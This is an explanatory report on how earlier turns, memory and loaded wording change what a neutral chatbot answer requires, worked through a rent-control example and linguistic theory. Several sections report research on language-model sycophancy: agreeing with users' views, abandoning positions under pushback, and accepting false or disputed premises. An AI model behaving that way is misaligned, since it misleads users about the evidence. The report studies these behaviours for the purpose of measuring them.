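# How conversational history changes what a neutral answer requires

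## What a neutral answer is and what counts as conversational history

A neutral answer to a contested question favours neither side beyond what the evidence supports. People often put such questions to chatbots in the middle of a conversation, whereas most discussion of neutrality looks at a single question and a single answer. The earlier part of the conversation can change what the asker wants to know. It can also push the answerer towards one side for no good reason, and an observer may find these two effects hard to tell apart.

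### Four meanings of "neutral"

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a report on how the company tests its Claude models for political slant, states that there is no agreed definition of political bias. "Neutral" has no agreed definition either. Some people use it to mean reticence, where the answerer voices no opinion of its own. Some mean equal space, with as many sentences for one side as for the other. Others mean even-handedness, where a supporter and an opponent of a policy who both ask for help get the same depth, effort and quality. And some mean following the evidence, even when it favors one side.

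Evidence can settle parts of the argument over whether abortion should be legal, such as how the number of abortions changed after a particular law, but it cannot settle how to weigh a fetus against a woman's freedom to decide. Following the evidence therefore gives no verdict, and reticence and equal space seem to fit well. They fit less well when people ask for help arguing one side. If one student wants a persuasive essay for abortion rights and another wants one against, a model that writes both equally well is even-handed, although neither essay gives the other side equal space. Anthropic sent several models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic from opposing political perspectives, and used a Claude model to grade the responses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, but only 46% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view.

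A model could be both reticent and even-handed by refusing to answer anyone. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal among eight techniques for approximating neutrality, and rates it well on fairness and safety but badly on usefulness and the user's freedom to get information. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats refusal without a valid reason as one of five forms of bias.

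Whether climate change is a hoax is a factual question with a settled answer. It is not a hoax, and a reticent model that declines to say so withholds the answer the asker needs. Giving both sides equal space does more damage, because it makes the weaker case look more credible than it is. Fisher and colleagues discuss this fault as "both-sidesism". A model can still be even-handed by giving a sceptic and an environmentalist the same facts and the same courtesy, but it cannot argue both cases with equally strong evidence, because no such evidence supports the hoax theory.

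This report defines a neutral answer as one that follows the evidence, because that standard works for both questions. The evidence supports a verdict on climate change but not on abortion. The other three standards are still useful for finding real faults, but none of them can serve as the definition.

Political philosophers met similar conflicts when they asked whether a state could be neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and his view that no institution can achieve all three. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, since it would mean that no outlook ends up gaining or losing followers. Fisher and colleagues add that a midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. They also draw on the philosopher Joseph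 Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. The definition can sensibly be read the same way, because an answer can favour one side slightly or grossly, and a test can measure how much.

### How history reaches a model

Each time the user writes, a chat model produces a continuation from the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. In the guide's examples, a lone greeting is 12 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and the next request, which contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question, is 30. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but the model still answers from all of it.

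A remark from the first message is still there, word for word, when the model answers the tenth, unless the software has trimmed the text. The model's own earlier answers are also text in the transcript, and programmers can insert replies that Claude never wrote, according to Anthropic's guide. An experimenter can therefore write matched histories, which are two or more conversations that end in the same question but differ in one controlled way before it, and compare the answers.

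A chatbot conversation usually starts with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company or programmer who runs the chatbot. Anthropic uses the system prompt on its own site to ask Claude to treat politics in a balanced way, and reports that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. On recent Claude models, a programmer can also add a system instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt.

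Memory features bring in material from earlier conversations. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT "saved memories", which were notes that the model wrote during a chat, typically after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a later background process that goes through many past chats, builds a picture of the user and supplies the relevant parts to new conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may list its sources below a response, but the page warns that the list can be incomplete.

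When a user opens a new chat and asks about a contested policy, the model may already have instructions or stored memory in its context. ChatGPT's temporary chats, with personalisation switched off, come closer to starting with an empty context, though they can still include a system prompt. "Conversational history" therefore has to cover everything in the model's context before the current question: instructions, documents, stored memory and earlier turns. A turn is one message by the user or the model.

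### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the most studied distortion, means shifting an answer towards the user's views or wishes without a reason that bears on its truth. Agreeing with a user because they are right is therefore not sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is excessive assent or flattery, from perspective sycophancy, in which the answer takes on the user's viewpoint. A model can describe a news story from a conservative or liberal perspective, for example, without endorsing anything.

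Much of the sycophancy in chat models comes from training on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chat model towards answers with a high predicted reward. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chat model learns to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

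Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes matters worse. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with the user before the training, and let β be the strength of the training. If β is small, their result for the change in that share comes to roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the other answers)

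Agreement grows whenever the last bracket is positive. The middle factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 if the model would have agreed half the time anyway, and about 0.02 if it would have agreed only 2% of the time because it is confident that the user is wrong. The same tilt in the rewards therefore moves the undecided model more than twelve times as far as the confident one. Shapira and colleagues concentrate on false beliefs, including the belief that climate change is a hoax, but the algebra holds for any yes-or-no feature of an answer. The pull toward agreement should therefore be strongest on contested questions where the model has no firm view. Their set-up also allows for a user whose stance emerges only over several turns.

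It is less clear how strongly real preference data favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded 41,783 examples from three collections of human judgments. In all three, the most common result was a tie, but the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and it depended heavily on who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a project with participants in five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training on human approval can therefore make a model sycophantic, but the strength of the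 effect depends on the raters.

Comparisons of models before and after tuning for chat are similarly mixed. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) told models to defend a position in a debate against a scripted user, who replied only that they disagreed and asked for the model's thoughts. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, held its position in 94% of its second answers, while the tuned version did so in 45%. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger Alibaba model, rose from 89% to 100% after tuning. Tuning for chat involves more than human approval, so these figures do not isolate the cause of the changes, but they show that a model can be tuned for chat without becoming more likely to abandon its position.

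### Rent control: one question, four histories

Rent control is a useful test case because its effects are well studied and people disagree about the values involved. Under rent control, a government sets rents, usually below the market level. Suppose a user sends a chat model this message: "My city may bring in rent control. So is it worth doing?" Here are four histories that could come before it.

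History A is empty. There are no earlier turns, no stored memory and no special instructions.

In history B, the user has sent three messages about tenants who fear eviction. The user first wrote, "My neighbour's rent has gone up twice in two years and she's scared she'll be evicted." The user then asked, "What usually happens to older tenants when they get priced out?" and "Would a cap on rents let people like her stay where they are?"

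In history C, the three messages are about new construction: "Hardly anyone is building flats to let in my city," "What makes a developer choose rental housing over something else?" and "Does a cap on rents change that decision?"

In history D, the user argues against the policy: "Rent control is just taking money from landlords." "It rewards whoever moved in first, and newcomers pay for it." "And nobody repairs a flat if they can't charge properly for it."

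In B, C and D, the model has replied to each message briefly and accurately, without giving a verdict on rent control. The final message is identical in all four cases.

Judging the answers requires knowing what an accurate answer contains. Perhaps the most comprehensive review is *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024), by the economist Konstantin Kholodilin of the German Institute for Economic Research. Kholodilin's *Rent Control* (2024), a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, covers 206 works from 1967 to 2024. It counts how many studies found that rent control lowered, raised or did not affect each of eight outcomes.

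| Outcome | Studies | Lower | No effect | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled homes | 65 | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 17 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Housing supply | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New construction | 16 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Residents' mobility | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Misallocation of homes | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Home ownership | 22 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

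Most studies find that rent control lowers rents for the tenants it covers. Most also find that other people pay more, that less housing gets built or stays on the market, and that landlords let buildings run down. "Misallocation" means that people live in homes that don't fit them. Kholodilin's example is a widow who stays in a large controlled flat while bigger households search for somewhere to live. Leaving out unpublished work doesn't change the pattern.

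These counts record only the direction of each finding, so a study that found a tiny drop in construction counts as much as one that found a collapse. They also pool very different schemes, from Berlin's rent freeze to New Jersey's moderate local rules, and Kholodilin concedes that the sample underrepresents work in languages other than English. Eviction, the neighbour's worry in history B, is not among the eight outcomes. The nearest is mobility, where 25 of 26 studies report that residents move less. That may mean that tenants like the neighbour can stay in their homes, or that people turn down better jobs to keep a cheap flat. Kholodilin's summary lists reduced mobility as a harm.

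The review does not give a verdict either. Kholodilin describes it as far from a complete picture of the net effects, and treats whether higher home ownership or lower inequality is good as a political judgement. An accurate answer to "So is it worth doing?" therefore reports that studies mostly agree on the direction of the main effects. It leaves open how much a current tenant's security should count against a future tenant's rent, because studies cannot settle that.

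The model might answer differently after each of the four histories. After history A, it might cover the main effects in order of importance. After B, it might open with lower rents and the chance to stay put, perhaps because the question has narrowed from the whole policy to people like the neighbour. After C, it might open with the 11 of 16 studies that found less construction. After D, it might grant the point about repairs, which 15 of 20 studies support, or go further and call the policy a mistake. It might also omit relevant findings, such as those on construction after B or lower rents after D. Fisher and colleagues define a strict standard, "uniform neutrality", under which a model gives roughly the same answer whatever background information it has about the user. If that standard extended to whole histories, nearly all of these differences would count as faults, including those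 that make an answer more useful to the person who asked. Which of them would be bias?

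## How earlier turns change what a later question asks

The same question can mean different things at different points in a conversation, so two accurate and impartial answers to "So is it worth doing?" may be quite different. To judge whether an answer favours one side, one needs to know what the user was asking. Philosophers and linguists have a detailed account of how earlier talk shapes later questions, and much of it applies to a chat with a model, although they developed it by thinking about people.

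### From relevance to the question under discussion

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed a "Cooperative Principle", under which speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at the stage it has reached. Under its more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. Grice illustrated relevance with the example of helping someone bake a cake. A person mixing the ingredients has no use for an oven cloth, but will want one later.

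Hearers rely on the maxims to work out what speakers mean beyond their words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew the garage was shut, so the driver, assuming that the passer-by is cooperating, can infer that it is, or at least may be, open. Grice called this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

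Grice admitted that his maxim "be relevant" concealed hard problems, including how relevance shifts during a conversation and how people legitimately change the subject. On his account, an answer has to fit the purpose of the conversation, but he gave no method for identifying that purpose.

Any such method would need a record of what the participants take for granted, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls the common ground. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) says a proposition belongs to this record if everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. A speaker who presupposes something treats it as part of the common ground. People can accept a proposition, meaning treat it as true for some reason, without believing it. For example, two guests at a party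 can discuss "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains mineral water, as long as the phrase identifies the right man.

Stalnaker had given the idea a more mathematical form in 1978, which Ted Sider's handout *Stalnaker on Assertion* summarises. The context set contains every possible situation compatible with what the speakers presuppose. If nobody objects to an assertion, it removes the situations in which it would be false. Suppose a user and a model have left open whether the city's cap on rents would cover the neighbour's flat and whether it would cover new buildings, which gives four possible situations. If the user then says that the cap will exempt new buildings, and the model accepts this, two remain. Stalnaker's first principle is that an assertion should be true in some of the situations in the context set and false in others. Repeating what everyone already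 accepts removes nothing, so a fact that belongs in a model's first reply may be useless to repeat later.

David Lewis's *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) includes more than propositions in the record of a conversation. It compares conversation with baseball, where correct play depends on the full score, a list of seven numbers. A batter may walk to first base after four balls, for example, but not after three. The score of a conversation includes what the speakers presuppose, which things are most prominent and how precise everyone has to be. Lewis imagined talking in a room where a cat called Bruce is dashing about. "The cat" means Bruce at first, but after several sentences about Albert, a cat who lives in New Zealand, it means Albert, although Bruce is still in the room. Unlike a baseball score, the conversational score also tends to adjust to make whatever someone has just said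 acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation, and it allows assumptions to enter the score without anyone stating them.

Standards of precision shift in the same way. "France is hexagonal" is true enough if people have accepted that Italy is boot-shaped, but not if someone has just pointed out how Italy differs from a boot. Lewis argued that claims made under different standards need not contradict each other, just as a speaker can truthfully say it is morning at breakfast and afternoon a few hours later.

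The linguist Craige Roberts then specified the purpose of conversation, which Grice had left vague. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012, a reissue of a 1996 paper) treats conversation as a shared attempt to answer questions, some of which nobody asks aloud. Each question introduces a set of alternatives. If Alice and Grace are the only candidates, the alternatives for "Who did Mary invite?" are that Mary invited Alice and that Mary invited Grace. A complete answer settles whether each alternative is true, so there are four complete answers (both, only Alice, only Grace, or neither). A partial answer settles at least one alternative. For example, "Mary didn't invite Grace" leaves open whether she invited Alice.

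Once the participants accept a question, it goes on top of a stack. It stays on the stack until they answer it or find that they can't. The question on top is the question under discussion. Speakers can place a smaller question above a larger one if a complete answer to the smaller would at least partly answer the larger. For example, someone who wants to know who ate what may start with what Hilary ate. Once the speakers have dealt with that question, it comes off the stack and the larger one is on top again. Roberts could then define an utterance as relevant if and only if it addresses the question under discussion.

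### Reading histories A, B and C

All the rent control histories end with the same message: "My city may bring in rent control. So is it worth doing?" The word "it" always refers to rent control in the user's city, but earlier turns can make one form of rent control more prominent than another. "Worth" leaves even more open, because it depends on whose gains and losses count and what the user hopes to achieve. Lewis made a similar point about "can" and "must", which depend on an often unspoken phrase such as "in view of what is known". With "worth", the unspoken phrase might be "for people who already rent here".

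Roberts (2011), in *Solving for Interpretation*, compares interpreting an utterance to solving simultaneous equations with several unknowns. In the rent control example, the unknowns are "it", "worth" and the question under discussion, and a guess about any one of them limits what the others could be.

To see what difference history makes, suppose a model gives this reply every time:

"Most studies find that rent control lowers rents for the tenants it covers. Most also find higher rents in other homes, less building and poorer upkeep. Whether the gain to current tenants outweighs the harm to everyone else depends on your values."

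**History A** is empty. The common ground contains little more than the fact that a city is considering rent control, and no group of people or version of the policy is prominent. The natural reading of the question is therefore the widest one, whether rent control would be good for the city as a whole. That depends on who gains, who loses, by how much, and how to weigh the gains against the losses. Studies give rough answers to most of these questions, but not to the last. Since the evidence doesn't provide a complete answer, the best a neutral model can do is give a good partial answer and identify what is left. The fixed reply does this in three sentences, so it is balanced after history A.

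**History B** consists of three messages about tenants who fear eviction, ending with "Would a cap on rents let people like her stay where they are?" The model has answered that question, so the question is off the stack and the answer is in the common ground. The larger question of what would protect tenants like the neighbour, which the user has been pursuing throughout, remains. The word "So" suggests that the user now wants a conclusion from what came before. On this reading, "it" is a cap that covers existing tenancies, and it is worth doing if the neighbour can stay in a decent home at a rent she can afford.

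Evidence can answer much of that question. In Kholodilin's review, most studies found lower rents in controlled homes, and nearly all found that residents moved less. The answer for someone in the neighbour's position is therefore "probably yes", if the cap covers her flat. A balanced answer also mentions that her landlord may spend less on repairs, and that she may face higher rents elsewhere if she ever has to move. It should include the fact that the review doesn't count evictions, which are what she fears. The fixed reply is evasive after history B because it repeats that rents fall, leaves out whether she could stay, and then refers the user to their own values.

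**History C** begins with the complaint that hardly anyone is building flats to let, and ends with the model answering a question about whether a cap changes developers' decisions. The remaining question is whether rent control would help with the shortage. "It" now refers to a cap from a developer's point of view, so whether the city exempts new buildings matters a great deal. By this standard, the policy is worth doing if more homes become available to rent.

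Most of the studies in the review found less construction and a smaller supply of housing, and only one found the opposite on each measure. A neutral answer is "probably not", with a warning that these studies cover very different schemes and that an exemption for new buildings could change the result. After history C, the fixed reply is beside the point. Only two of its words, "less building", address the user's question, and the model has already told the user about that. The reply then presents the matter as one of values, although the user has made clear what they want and the studies are directly relevant to it.

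So one user hears "probably yes" and the other "probably not". The answers are compatible, because a cap could both keep the neighbour in her flat and discourage developers. Lewis's remark about morning and afternoon applies here, since each answer is correct by the standard in force when the model gives it.

These readings are likely but not certain. In history B the final message mentions the whole city, so the user may no longer be thinking only of the neighbour. Roberts points out that people usually have practical aims outside the conversation that direct their questions. If the user is about to vote on the proposal, they have reason to care about its effects on other renters too. A sensible reply to B would first answer for tenants like the neighbour, then add a sentence about who else would pay. A reply to C could likewise mention that existing tenants would usually pay less.

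### What a balanced answer implies

A model can describe both sides accurately and still leave the user with a false belief. In an example from Grice that helps explain this, someone wants to know whether a claim is true, and the speaker replies that it is, that this is certain, and that the evidence is such-and-such. Grice argued that if the speaker added the extra material on purpose, it would indirectly convey that the claim is to some degree controversial. The hearer assumes that a cooperative speaker has a reason for saying more than the question needed, and a dispute would be a good reason.

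Suppose a user asks only, "Do rents in controlled flats usually go down?" A model could reply that some economists find lower rents, while others find no change or even an increase. Someone checking each sentence of that reply would find no error, but the user will probably conclude that the research is split, when 56 of 65 studies agree. Grice noted that a speaker can imply something false by saying something true.

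Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, and here the numbers would be enough. "Yes, 56 of 65 studies found a fall, and only three found a rise" still includes the exceptions, but it doesn't suggest that the evidence is evenly split.

Mentioning the other side can also sound like a rebuke. In another of Grice's examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls an acquaintance an old bag, and after an appalled silence someone remarks on the delightful weather. By ignoring the insult, the second speaker implies that the first has committed a social gaffe. Suppose history B has run to six turns about the neighbour, and the user asks how the neighbour could challenge her rent increase. The model explains the procedure and adds that landlords face rising costs too. Since this doesn't help with the challenge, the user may look for another reason the model brought it up, and decide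 that the model thinks they are being unfair to landlords.

This case is milder than the tea party because landlords' costs are relevant to rent, and Grice's example doesn't show how often people take offence. The model can also avoid the problem by giving its real reason for mentioning the costs. If a tribunal would take them into account, the neighbour needs to know about them, and a reply that explains this is unlikely to be read as a rebuke.

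Leaving out the other side also implies something about it. Grice described a reference for a philosophy job that praises the candidate's English and attendance but never mentions philosophy, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at it. Similarly, a reply to history A that listed only the benefits of rent control would suggest that it had no serious costs.

All of this assumes the user thinks the model chose what to include. A user who has noticed that a chatbot adds the opposing view to every answer may stop reading anything into it. But Grice thought even unintended extra detail could do harm, because it might lead the hearer to doubt that the speaker was as certain as they claimed.

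### Evidence from surveys

Grice, Stalnaker, Lewis and Roberts worked mainly from invented examples, but survey researchers have tested whether earlier questions change what people take a later one to mean. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe an experiment in which they asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before the US Congress. Among people who had just answered a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% of those who had answered unrelated questions. In a third group, who answered the inflation questions scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% favoured it.

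Their explanation is that the block of questions led people to think the bill was meant to fight inflation. When they repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared if the wording made clear what the issue was. This supports the explanation, since people who already understand a question don't need to infer its meaning from earlier ones.

In a well-known experiment, published in 1991 as *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole, varying the order and presentation of the two questions. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 0 when the sets are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

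| Order and presentation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Life first, then marriage | 0.32 |
| Marriage first, then life | 0.67 |
| Marriage first, then life, after a joint introduction | 0.18 |
| Marriage first, then life "aside from" the relationship | 0.20 |

Marital satisfaction accounted for about 10% of the variation in life satisfaction (the squared correlation) when people were asked about their life first, and about 45% when they were asked about their marriage first. Schwarz and colleagues' explanation was that people who have just been thinking about their marriage give it more weight when judging their life.

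That can't explain the drop to 0.18, because these people also answered the marriage question first. The only difference was an introduction saying they would be asked two questions, one about their marriage and one about their life in general. The introduction presented the questions as parts of one conversation, and people in a conversation avoid giving the same information twice. They had already reported on their marriage, so they took the general question to be about everything else. When the researchers explicitly asked about life "aside from" the relationship, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.20.

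The experiment therefore separates two effects of conversational history. Earlier turns can give a topic extra weight merely because someone has just mentioned it, and they can change what a later question means.

The joint introduction also suggests another reading of history B. The user has already heard about tenants like the neighbour, so "So is it worth doing?" might mean "Leaving people like her aside, is it worth doing?" History can exclude an earlier topic from a question as well as narrow the question to it. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a similar result. People who had first rated the standards of young drivers rated drivers in general less negatively, apparently because they had left the young ones out.

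Effects like these vary widely between studies. Bet On It's *Grist for Arnold's Mill* quotes Daniel Kahneman and colleagues on an experiment that asked students how happy they were in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was -0.012 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. But Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological findings, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only a small effect on reported life satisfaction and that the pattern differed between studies. Tourangeau and Rasinski also note that the effect of asking about marriage first doesn't always replicate. They suggest that after a long series of specific questions, people may take the general one as a request to sum up and so leave nothing out.

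The evidence shows that earlier questions can change the meaning of a later one, but not that they usually do, and the direction of the change is hard to predict from it. The studies were of people, and a language model may interpret the same sequence of questions differently.

### Does history excuse any slant?

If history determines the question, people could defend almost any one-sided answer by claiming that the user had asked a one-sided question. In history D, for instance, the user makes three arguments against rent control. If a model then listed only the policy's harms, people could defend the answer by claiming that the conversation was about harms.

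Earlier turns may legitimately change an answer by changing which question the user is asking or by supplying evidence. Otherwise they should make no difference to its substance, because they don't affect which answer to that question is true. One can check this by writing the question out in full so that it no longer depends on history, much as Schwarz and colleagues did when they added "aside from" to the life satisfaction question. History B's question would become "Is rent control a good way to help older tenants who fear eviction to stay in their homes?" A model that gets this message in an empty chat should report the same findings, with the same confidence, as it does after history B. If its answer is more favorable to rent control after B, the difference needs some other justification.

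History D fails to excuse the one-sided answer for a different reason. It doesn't narrow the question. The user makes claims that favour "no", but then asks whether the policy is worth doing, and "yes" is still a possible answer. In Stalnaker's terms, the user's claims become common ground only if the model accepts them. It can accept that upkeep usually suffers, because most studies support this, without accepting that rent control is "just taking money from landlords", which is partly a moral judgement. So the question is about as wide after D as after A. The model should respond to the user's arguments, but a list of harms would answer only part of the question.

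A harder problem is deciding what the question is. A model that tends to agree with users could pick whichever reading lets it agree and answer that one accurately. The theory can't rule this out, since several readings may fit the same history. The simplest safeguard is for the model to say which question it is answering, with a phrase such as "For tenants in your neighbour's position", so that the user can object if they meant something else.

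Remarks like this fit awkwardly into Roberts's theory. The thesis *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that the requirement to answer the question under discussion leads to false predictions about "metadiscursive" remarks, which comment on the conversation itself. "I'm assuming you mean the whole city" gives the user no information about rent control, but it is useful because a user who knows which question the model answered is less likely to mistake a verdict on one part of the policy for a verdict on all of it.

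## Assumptions and loaded wording carried over from earlier turns

A user can settle part of a contested question without arguing for it or even stating it, usually through a presupposition, something the user's wording takes for granted. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, imagine Peter asking Mary how old the king of France is. Mary knows France has no king. She can say so, which corrects Peter but embarrasses him a little. If she makes up a number instead, Peter will think she also believes the king exists.

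*Principles of Presupposition in Development* (Aravind, Fox and Hackl, 2022) describes two ways a presupposition can get into the common ground. Either everyone already accepted it, or a cooperative listener accepts it on hearing the sentence, which Lewis called accommodation. Conversation would be very slow without accommodation. If someone mentions "my neighbour's landlord", nobody asks for proof that the neighbour rents. But a listener who lets a disputed claim pass in the same way appears to agree with it, and later turns can build on the claim. The philosopher Rae Langton, who gave Stockholm University's *Wedberg Lectures 2022* (2022), calls it "blocking" when the listener instead challenges the presupposition and so prevents accommodation.

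### From turn 1 to turn 5

Suppose a user starts a chat by asking, "Which tenants have suffered most from the profiteering that pushed up rents in my city?" At turn 2 the model replies that older and poorer tenants have suffered most from the profiteering. The user then asks what other cities have done to stop profiteering, and at turn 4 the model lists rent caps, fines and public registers of landlords. At turn 5 the user writes, "My city can only afford one policy. To deal with the cause, should it cap rents or help developers build flats?"

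In turn 1, the user called the rent increases "profiteering", which implies both a moral judgement (the increases were unfair) and a causal claim (landlords' greed produced them). If profiteering is the cause, the answer is a cap, but nobody has argued that it is the cause. A rival explanation is that the city has too few homes. On that view, the studies in Kholodilin's review that found less construction under rent control are strong evidence against a cap. Each of the model's replies was reasonable given the one before, yet the model has ended up recommending a cap because of the user's word.

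The model could have treated that word in four ways.

| Response | What the model might write at turn 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | "Older tenants have suffered most from the profiteering." | Treats a disputed cause as settled |
| Rephrase | "Older tenants have suffered most from the rent increases." | The user may not notice, and may assume the model agrees |
| Flag | "Older tenants have suffered most. People disagree about whether profiteering or a housing shortage caused the increases." | An extra sentence, which may seem off the point |
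| Reject | "Profiteering didn't cause the increases." | Needs evidence that the model doesn't have, and embarrasses the user |

The model has the same choices at turn 4, but adopting the word now does more damage, because a list of ways to stop profiteering leaves out construction. Rephrasing is also harder, since a list of ways to "bring down rents" answers a wider question than the user asked, and the model has to explain why it included new building. If the model flags the word only after turn 5, it has to undo the framing of two earlier replies, and the user may fairly ask why it didn't mention the dispute sooner.

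There is some experimental evidence that corrections work less well when they come late. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini models short writing, planning and coding tasks, with the same information in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 42.8% of the time when an ambiguous request came before the clarification, and 50.0% when the clarification came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 45.7% and 55.4% of the time, respectively. In a smaller test, an ordinary clarification led to success in 17.5% of cases. Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised this to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation.

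These tasks were not political, the assumptions were the model's own guesses, and Lin and colleagues don't rule out other effects of message order. Still, the result suggests that a model that reaches turn 5 without having objected should say that its earlier replies took profiteering for granted, then work out the answer again from the start. Adding a caveat to a recommendation for a cap is probably not enough.

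Even an early note that a claim is disputed can get lost if software shortens a long conversation by summarising it. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of the summaries they examined presented an open question as settled. A summary might keep "profiteering pushed up rents" but omit the remark that people disagree about it.

### False premises, disputed premises and partisan names

The neutral response to an assumption depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose the user asks, "How much have rents fallen since my city capped them in 2019?" and the city has never capped rents. Kissine and Pantazi's *Pragmatic Accommodation* gives the standard view that a statement can't be true or false unless its presupposition is true. No figure would be a correct answer, so a neutral model should say that there was no cap, whichever side the mistake helps. It can then answer the question the user probably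 had in mind, such as how rents have changed since 2019.

The claim about profiteering is disputed, so accepting it would favour the user's side and rejecting it would favour the other. A neutral model can instead say that a rent cap addresses the cause if landlords are charging far more than their costs justify and tenants have nowhere else to go, and that building homes addresses it if the city is short of them. The model can add any evidence it has about which is more likely, such as how many flats are empty.

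Opposing sides sometimes agree on what a thing is but use different names for it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the example of "inheritance tax" and "death tax", and classes adopting one side's term as a bias towards that side. A neutral answer must be the same whichever name the user chooses. A model can usually use the plainer term without comment, because a user who asks about the death tax knows which tax they mean and hasn't made a mistake.

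One way to check whether a word is only a name or also contains a factual claim is to replace it with a plain description and see whether a claim disappears. Nothing factual is lost when "death tax" becomes "tax on what people leave when they die". But replacing "profiteering" with "rent increases" removes a claim about why rents rose, so the original word contained a premise as well as an attitude.

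In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question's wording and assumptions change the stance of models' answers. They asked ten models questions on ten contentious topics, using material from the United States, Britain and Australia. In one condition, they wrote two versions of each question that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they built in opposing assumptions, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. They scored the stance of each answer on a five-point scale.

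Switching from one side's terms to the other's moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and switching premises moved it by 1.14. Changing only the terms reversed which side the answer favored in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna's answers switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

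The larger effect of premises is partly an artefact of the multiple-choice version, in which models rated separate statements from each side. A model could agree both that immigrants strain services and that they help the economy without changing its position on policy. The effect of terms is harder to justify, although Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that some contested terms themselves suggest factual claims. These tests all used single questions, so they don't show whether a loaded word at turn 1 has the same effect at turn 5. The effect may be weaker by then because other text has intervened, or stronger because the model has repeated the word.

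### Do models object to false premises?

Models often fail to reject a false premise even when they answer correctly if asked about it directly. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with the positions of four German parties. They asked three models directly whether a party held a position, and also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had found out that the party held the opposite position. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false premise in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded ones. Even when it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise every time in only about 53% of cases. GPT-4o was also better at confirming true statements than at denying false ones. The researchers compare this to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face.

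These models date from 2024, and many newer ones reason at length before replying. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning helps. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. When the requests were most insistent, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%.

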